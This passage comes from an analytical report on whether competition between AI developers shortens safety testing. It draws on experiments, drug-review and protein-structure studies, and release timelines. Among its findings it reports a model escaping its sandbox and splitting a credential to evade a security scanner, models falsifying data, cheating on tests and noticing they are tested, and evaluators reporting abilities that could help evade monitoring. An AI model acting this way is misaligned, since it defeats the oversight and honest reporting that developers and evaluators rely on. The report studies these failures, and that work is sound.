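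There is also an opposite bias, because some critics stay quiet out of fear or for financial reasons. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. The following month, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. In 2026, by contrast, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Their support is stronger evidence than another resignation letter would be, because they had more to lose.

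Court testimony partly solves the problem. A witness under oath has to answer questions that the writer of a resignation letter can avoid, such as the funding question Campbell answered. But lawyers choose which witnesses to call, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to look for safety researchers who were satisfied.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) relies on a panel of 272 experts from many countries rather than on people who had quit in protest. The panel took part in a Delphi study in late 2025, in which members answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous ratings and reasons. Over three rounds, the experts assessed 24 AI risks, each rating the severity of risks within their own expertise.

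Experts rated the expected severity of competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states that leads to unsafe releases, at 3.49 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities had the same score, as did AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and no risk scored higher. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6 per cent if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 7 per cent with practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

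The chance fell proportionally more for races than for dangerous capabilities, where it dropped from 21.5 to 12 per cent. The panel may therefore have thought races easier to control than the capabilities. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the countermeasures vague, so each expert could have imagined different ones, and the study can't show which would work.

The percentages also need careful reading because the experts may have pictured very different events. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. People who specialise in races may take them more seriously than other AI experts do.

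Saeri and colleagues told a panel of experts that competition increases the risk of "unsafe and error-prone systems" and asked how severe the harm would be. The definition already assumed a link between racing and unsafe releases, so the experts' ratings don't test the claim that competition crowds out safety work.

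## Experiments on racing, and measured cases from other industries

Researchers can study the effect of competition by putting people in an artificial race, or by finding a field where some people work under time pressure and comparable people don't. These methods come closer to showing what a company would have done without a rival, which testimony and expert ratings can't show. Drug regulation and structural biology (the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules) both allow the second kind of comparison and keep records of how good the work turned out to be.

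### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through an online platform and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

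The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe moves also earned more within the round. Players got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. But a player who won or tied, and only such a player, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game but did not harm the other player. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

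The table gives the expected points per player in a nine-round game and the share of participants' moves that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Actual share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so they have no reason to regret racing. At 90 per cent, two reckless players lose almost everything, but participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Some of those moves made sense. Against a player who is always Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds turns a tie into a win and raises the expected score from 59 to 99, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. But both players can see this, and if both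 keep adding Unsafe moves to stay level, they end up with the result in the third column.

### Failed predictions and later findings

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

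The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing the first results. Participants in this group played Unsafe more often than those in the 60 per cent group, and the difference was just statistically significant. The comparison is rough because the treatments ran at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, although nationality did not significantly predict how people played.

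The findings the paper emphasises came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that researchers had not committed in advance to testing. The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. When a rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that a participant would play Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high (logistic regression coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A participant who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time. In the model the researchers had registered in advance, which accounts for differences between pairs in how often they played Unsafe overall, the coefficient was only 0.282, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

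The result in the paper's title is less secure. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than those who were ahead. The difference was barely significant when the analysis controlled for the participant's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again. The data are therefore some evidence that falling behind tempts careful players to switch to Unsafe, but not that it makes everyone more reckless.

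Exploratory findings need replication because a researcher who tests enough patterns will find some by chance. Testing ten unrelated patterns in pure noise gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The imitation finding is more likely to replicate than the effect of falling behind, because its p-value in the main analysis is much smaller.

Even if participants do imitate their rivals, the size of the effect is uncertain because the two players in a pair influence each other. A participant who plays Unsafe all the time may provoke the rival into doing the same. The rival's moves will then predict the participant's next move without having caused it. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their coefficients are associations, not causal effects. A new experiment could avoid this problem by matching people with a computer that plays a fixed sequence of moves.

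They also modeled a population that uses four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. The model roughly reproduces the differences between the treatments, but this is a weak test because they chose the strategies after looking at the data.

The experiment has a larger limitation as evidence for the crowding-out claim. Every participant had a rival, and the experiment varied only the cost of taking risks, so it can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone.

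Paid participants also differ from firms in ways that could push the result in either direction. A person who stands to win £2 in a twenty-minute session may gamble for fun, whereas a company has lawyers, a reputation and employees who object. On the other hand, players knew exactly how dangerous each move was, which an AI developer doesn't. Players also saw each other's moves after every round, while companies can hide how much testing they have skipped. Finally, a careless player risked only their own earnings, and a company may take less care when most of the harm would fall on others.

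### Drug approvals close to a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has agreed to review new drugs by set deadlines. By 2008 it promised to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half of its budget for reviewing new drugs. The agency has no rival, so researchers can use its deadlines to study time pressure without competition.

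Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the best-known study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They then checked which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

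The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both versions:

| | Approved near a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Share with severe problems, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Share with severe problems, July 2008 | 15% | 5% |
| Number of drugs, July 2008 | 88 | 226 |

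Carpenter admitted that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but said that the FDA's own records were missing many too. He also put his raw data online. The corrections reduced the ratio between the two groups from nearly five to three. Severe problems are rare, with the revised percentages amounting to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of missing warnings can change the ratio considerably. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, so some difference probably exists, but its size is very uncertain.

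The difference does not prove that haste caused the problems. Deadlines help isolate the effect of haste because their dates depend on when a company applies, not on how dangerous its drug is. But reviewers choose when to approve a drug before the deadline. If they pass the easy cases early and argue about the difficult ones until the last month, drugs approved near the deadline will have more problems later even if nobody rushed. Drugs approved just after a deadline would be a better comparison, because they probably include difficult cases too, but their reviewers had already given up on meeting the date. The 5 per cent figure combines all the other drugs, so it can't separate the two explanations.

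Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the subject with a larger analysis in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and found that the FDA's decisions pile up just before deadlines. That finding is fairly secure, but the link to later safety problems remained in dispute. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the 2012 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's reply in 2008. The agency had a stake in defending its reviews, but that does not make its corrections wrong, and Carpenter accepted some of them.

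### Proteins that several teams want

The evidence from structural biology is stronger because there is much more of it and quality is measured more exactly. Scientists work out the three-dimensional shape of a protein and deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on technical measures such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. The team that publishes a structure first gets most of the credit.

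Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the archive. They used facts that scientists knew before starting each project, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers discussing it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They called this prediction the project's potential and used it to estimate how important the protein had looked in advance.

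High-potential proteins attracted more competition. Comparing proteins near the top of the range with proteins near the bottom (the 90th and 10th percentiles), Hill and Stein found that:

- the chance that two or more teams were racing for the same structure was about 4 percentage points higher, from a base of 6 per cent
- teams finished about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years after the main data collection
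- quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein tested whether quality was lower because important proteins are harder to solve. When they adjusted for the size of each molecule, which predicts difficulty well, the effect on quality shrank by only a tenth. The loss of quality also remained when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so it isn't just that careless people choose fashionable proteins. The difference in speed was no longer significant in that comparison.

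Their best test uses a group of scientists with little reason to race. Publicly funded structural-genomics consortia aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty explained the poor quality of high-potential structures, the consortia's quality should fall with potential just as steeply as other teams' does. It fell much less steeply, and the consortia spent more time on high-potential proteins, while other teams spent less. Subtracting the consortia's pattern from the other teams' suggests that competition shortens the work by about four months and lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

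This comparison assumes that the consortia differ from other labs only in their interest in winning. But they also had larger teams and mostly worked on simpler molecules, and a large team might maintain its standards on a difficult protein for reasons unrelated to competition. For low-potential proteins, the two groups produced work of similar quality, which suggests that the consortia weren't just better at the job.

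A more direct approach gave mixed results. Structures that had actually been in a race were not detectably worse than others. Hill and Stein argue that this is because scientists respond to rivals they fear, many of whom never appear in the archive. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the extra competition was associated with about two months less work and a loss of 0.2 standard deviations in quality. Taken literally, the same estimate implies that going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

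### Asking scientists to imagine a rival

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied competition at random. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having preliminary results for a project. Some read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and the others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months, and the second in 17.

The scientists then said which of six kinds of check they would carry out before submitting the paper, such as repeating the key experiments or reviewing the computer code. When a rival was likely, the average score for these checks fell by only 3.4 per cent, though repeating or adding experiments fell by 5 to 10 per cent. A survey of 8,237 researchers in structural biology and other sciences, from ecology to social psychology, gave broadly similar results.

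The scientists thus listed almost the same checks with a third less time, which is another sign that days are a poor measure of testing. However, the answers could understate the damage. Scientists may not want to admit they would skip a check, and someone who ticks "thorough code review" under pressure may do a less thorough one. Only about one in ten structural biologists who received the survey completed it.

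In a 2019 laboratory game that Hill and Stein cite, Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex observed behaviour instead of asking about it. Players gathered information to answer a question and could stop whenever they liked. Those who could lose the reward to a faster rival gathered less information and made more mistakes. Unlike the AI race game, this experiment had a group without rivals, so it shows that competition made players less careful, though in a very simple task.

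### What haste cost, and who repaired it

Chemists need a fairly sharp picture of a protein to design a drug that fits it, and by one common standard about 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary labs were too blurred for this. Hill and Stein found that other teams later recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, counting the best deposited version of each structure.

Improving a structure was slow and expensive because it usually meant growing new crystals and starting again. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure probably overstates the cost of racing, because it counts every repeated structure, including those no better than the original.

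Structural biologists seem to have cut corners even though coming second was still worth a good deal. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish their work, although it attracted less attention. Mathematical models of AI races predict that competitors will take full precautions if coming second is nearly as good as winning. Perhaps the biologists overestimated what they would lose by coming second.

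### From drugs and proteins to AI models

| | Drug review | Structural biology | AI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Deadlines agreed in advance | Fear that another team will publish first | Rivals, customers, investors and launch dates |
| Who does the checks | A public agency | The team that is racing | Mostly the company that is racing |
| Who bears the harm | Patients | Later researchers and drug developers | Users, the public and the company |
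| Measure of quality | Later warnings and withdrawals | Standard technical scores | No agreed measure |
| Repair | Warning label or withdrawal | A new experiment, often years later | An update, unless people have downloaded the model |

AI developers resemble the structural biologists in that the people who want to finish first also decide how carefully to check. Testers inside a company are more like the drug reviewers, because they have no prize to win but must finish by a date that someone else has set. The FDA's deadlines come from a formal agreement, and the agency promises to meet them for only 90 per cent of applications, so reviewers have some room to be late. An AI company, by contrast, can move its own launch date at any time, though it may lose customers by doing so.

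Hill and Stein found that the most important projects suffer most. This would be worrying if it held for AI, because the most capable models attract the strongest competition and need the most testing. It may not hold, because a developer's safety framework may require extra tests for a more capable model, whereas a more important protein doesn't automatically get more checks. But nobody can tell from a safety framework alone whether the company runs those tests in full when a rival is about to launch. That would take data on what developers do under competition, like the data Hill and Stein had for protein research.

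Repair also works differently for AI models. A company can change a model on its own servers within days, so a rushed release does less lasting damage when users quickly notice and report a fault. But the company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and an update can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

Neither of the two measured cases involves AI developers, and Fernández Domingos and Han write that direct empirical evidence on races of this kind "remains limited". The same methods could work for AI. Researchers could compare models that a company launched just ahead of a rival with models it launched when no rival was close, and count the serious faults that emerged later. An event that delayed the rival for unrelated reasons, such as a fire at a data centre, would make the comparison more convincing.

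The main obstacle is the small number of models. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the revised drug figures (15 against 5 per cent), a researcher would need about 140 releases in each group. The leading developers would probably need several years to launch that many major models. A finer measure than serious faults, such as the hours testers spent on each model or the tests they completed before launch, would reduce the number of releases needed.

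## Testing time and safety reports in actual model releases

AI companies do not publish how many hours their testers spend on each model, so outsiders have to rely on press reports and the dates when outside evaluators got access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects many of these dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did much of the research, and miclchen checked a sample.

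Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe external access ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. The table adds a figure from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "UK institute" means the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

| Model and launch | Testing time reported | Who reported it | System card |
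|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Financial Times | At launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for tests of severe risks, about ten weeks for outside testers | Press reports, OpenAI | 12 weeks later |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days for METR | METR | At launch |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days for METR | OpenAI, METR | At launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unknown | – | About 3 weeks later |
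| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers, three weeks for METR | Financial Times, METR | At launch |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unknown | – | About 6 weeks later |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks for METR | METR | At launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Under a week for Apollo and the UK institute | Charnock and colleagues | At launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days for the UK institute | Anthropic | At launch |
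| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days for the UK institute | Anthropic | At launch |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days for SecureBio, a biosecurity group | OpenAI | At launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3 days for Apollo | OpenAI | At launch |

These models may not be typical, because developers and evaluators often don't disclose how long the tests took. For example, when METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it listed the kinds of access OpenAI had provided but gave no duration.

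### Late and missing system cards

The dates of system cards are the most reliable part of the record because anyone can check them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and dated its card 20 August. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki page, lists GPT-4.1 as released without a technical safety report. OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

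A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, because writing up the results also takes time. But outside testers did work on GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, about six weeks after its launch. This may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI launched only the text and image functions in May and held back the new voice mode until the summer.

Late safety reports matter most to customers who adopt a model quickly. If the Pentagon had applied its 30-day target for adopting new models to GPT-4o or Grok 4, its staff would have been using the model before the developer had described the safety tests.

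OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, then revised it several times in September. In one revision it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, and in another it added that the lack of failures in the alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable. Publishing promptly and correcting mistakes in public still serves users better than publishing nothing for three months.

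### From six months to days

The best-known evidence that testing has shrunk is a Financial Times report from April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (Investing.com, 2025) says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter. They said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to assess OpenAI's models, compared with six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* (City AM) reports that a current tester called the change "reckless". One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

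The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report's two complaints about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had committed to training special versions of its models to see how much they could help with, for example, biological weapons, but had done so only with older and less capable models. It also let testers work on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

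The comparison between six months and a few days is less fair than it looks, because the six months cover OpenAI's entire preparation of GPT-4 for release, while the days are the time particular teams had for particular tests. GPT-4o shows how much the choice of what to count matters, since its testing took either one week or ten weeks, depending on which testers one includes.

Comparisons are fairer when they follow one evaluator over time. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its time with OpenAI's models therefore increased in the same month that the Financial Times reported a cut for other testers. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months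 later.

Nearly all of these periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI gives as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations of serious risks. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR got access exactly four weeks before the launch, though its own work took three weeks.

### What the evaluators could not finish

Besides shorter testing periods, evaluators face the shared, rate-limited connections that Axios described in July 2026, which can reduce testing even when the number of days stays the same. For example, if an evaluator needs 10,000 test runs and the connection allows 2,000 a day, the work takes five days alone on the connection and twenty days if it is shared equally with three others.

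More time would not solve every problem, because some tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. A test that used twenty such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

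The best evidence comes from evaluators who named work that they could not do:

- Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic had supplied the first checkpoint 12 days before the launch.
- After the UK institute found a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed them and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).
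- The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. It noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Apollo finished some tests of Astra in its three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one of its higher settings. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

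These cases are more informative than a count of days because they identify safety work that nobody outside the company completed before launch. Each time, the developer could have waited and chose not to, which is fairly good evidence that the launch took priority over the outside test. We can't tell from these cases whether the company had answered the same question with its own tests, or whether a rival influenced the launch date.

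Companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators are also in a weak position to ask for more. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion based on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 cites METR's testing as consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model remains well below the company's engineers at AI research. How strongly such testing supports a company's view depends on how long METR had and what it could see.

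### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one failed release in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

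The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the checks before launch looked good. The model did well on automated tests of its skills and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

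The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch to get a feel for it. Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and launched the model because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the experts.

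The user trial was also a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and it also used such ratings as one measure when judging user trials. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the user trial results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish the known limitations of small updates.

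The case gives only limited support to the claim that release pressure crowds out safety work. OpenAI mentioned no deadline or rival in its account, and another week of the same tests would probably have produced the same favourable results. However, a company has reason to blame a gap in its methods rather than its own haste. OpenAI had not yet built the research on emotional reliance into its launch process, and it went ahead when the evidence conflicted, which both suggest that release had priority. Delaying a routine update for a week to find out what was bothering the experts would have done the company little harm.

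### Faster tests or fewer tests

OpenAI mainly attributes its shorter tests to automation, which is a good explanation where computers do the testing. Part of the automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equal to one chip running for almost 23 years or about 2,800 chips running for three days. Both this search and Apollo's three days of testing were for the same release, so neither figure alone shows how thorough Astra's testing was.

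Automation helps less with faults that nobody thought to test for, as the sycophantic update shows. People also still have to interpret the results. METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. More test runs would have reduced the random error, but people would still have had to decide how to count the cheating.

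Another innocent explanation is that many releases are small updates. Evaluators can reuse their tests from the previous version, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that the most basic level of access may be enough for a minor update. Companies can also start outside tests before a model is finished, as OpenAI did when it gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5. Neither point fully explains the Astra case. OpenAI described Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and it was the first to reach the critical level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Apollo also had a near-final version for only those three days.

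Efficiency and crowding out lead to different predictions about unfinished work. If tests have simply become faster, companies should still complete the tests they planned, and users should find no more serious faults after launch than they used to. If release pressure is cutting tests, staff should drop or shorten more of the planned ones, especially when managers have fixed the launch date early. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need:

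- the test plan as it stood before anyone set a launch date
- a log of the tests that staff completed, shortened or dropped, with reasons
- the staff hours and computing power that went into each test
- the date on which managers chose the launch day, and any later changes to it.

A company could also estimate how many faults its tests miss by having two teams search independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults, which makes a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, and about 5 remain. If only 3 faults were the same, the estimated total would be 100, and 68 would remain. In the second case the company has stopped testing too early, whether the teams had three days or three months. (The method, which ecologists use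 to count fish, gives too low a total if both teams tend to find the same easy faults.)

### Releasing gradually to learn about harms

Companies defend short tests on the more principled ground that some harms show up only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for limited, monitored release for this reason. Its main example is a model built to work by itself for long periods, which OpenAI first made available to a limited group inside the company.

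The model was more persistent than its predecessors. In one case OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, an office messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case it split an access credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then let some staff use the model again.

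This is good evidence that tests before deployment will miss problems, even with plenty of time. It is weaker evidence for quick public release, because OpenAI found the failures through use by its own staff. A company could therefore accept the argument and still keep a model in limited use for months.

A developer also cannot always undo what happens during a limited release. OpenAI soon closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the model's method and later used it in a series of record-breaking entries. This was harmless because the method only trained a small language model faster, but a new technique for breaking into computers would have been just as hard to take back.

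The sycophantic update does not fully support either side. The small user trial, the gradual part of the release, failed to reveal the fault. Full release revealed it within about two days, and OpenAI could reverse the update, but by then it had gone out to everyone.

Learning from public use also depends on whether outsiders can test the released product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic's safeguards made the model safer to release, but they also blocked some of the evaluators' test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts for 30 days.

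### Harm before the public release

The testing times above all run up to public launch, which may be the wrong deadline for some risks. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing, and its long-running model escaped its sandbox during internal use. For GPT-5, METR considered the risk that a model might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. That speedup would happen inside a developer even if the model were never released.

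A longer period before release could increase the risks from using a model inside the company. If a company tests a model for six months while its own engineers use thousands of copies to write code, the delay protects the public from misuse during that time, but the company is exposed to whatever the model does by itself.

OpenAI has partly accepted this reasoning. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that safeguards against unauthorised actions by a model must cover development as well as release. For Astra, the company introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before more staff could use the model for coding.

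METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks the usual pre-release tests cannot rule this out, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Tests for misuse still have to be finished by the public launch, because most people who might want a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon don't work at an AI company. Tests of what a model does by itself have to be finished before staff give it tools and a network connection. Companies announce the launch date, but outsiders rarely learn when internal use began. A developer could rush the tests of what the model does by itself without changing the testing times that it or its evaluators report.

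## What company safety rules say about competitors, and when companies paused

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, and some use them to explain what they will do if a rival takes fewer precautions. OpenAI added such a clause in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, partly because its competitors might keep going. Yet both companies held back models that year.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

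OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability if, for example, it gives a beginner meaningful help with making a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. High-capability models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide.

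Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so allowing High-capability models with good safeguards was a smaller change than it sounds. The clause on rivals was a bigger one. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may adjust them only if

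- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs only one unguarded model. If a rival already offers one, strict safeguards at OpenAI protect few people and still get in the way of legitimate researchers. The argument is much weaker for models that might cause harm by themselves, because each badly controlled model adds its own danger.

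The last condition also permits a large drop in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 of 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 20, OpenAI could stop 21 and still be more protective. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Under a less noticed provision, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much weight it gave that risk.

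Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought competitive pressure, not safety, drove the company's decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the clause as a response to a changing field and stressed its conditions. The public notice requirement has some value, because outsiders should find out if OpenAI ever uses the clause.

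### Anthropic's promise to pause

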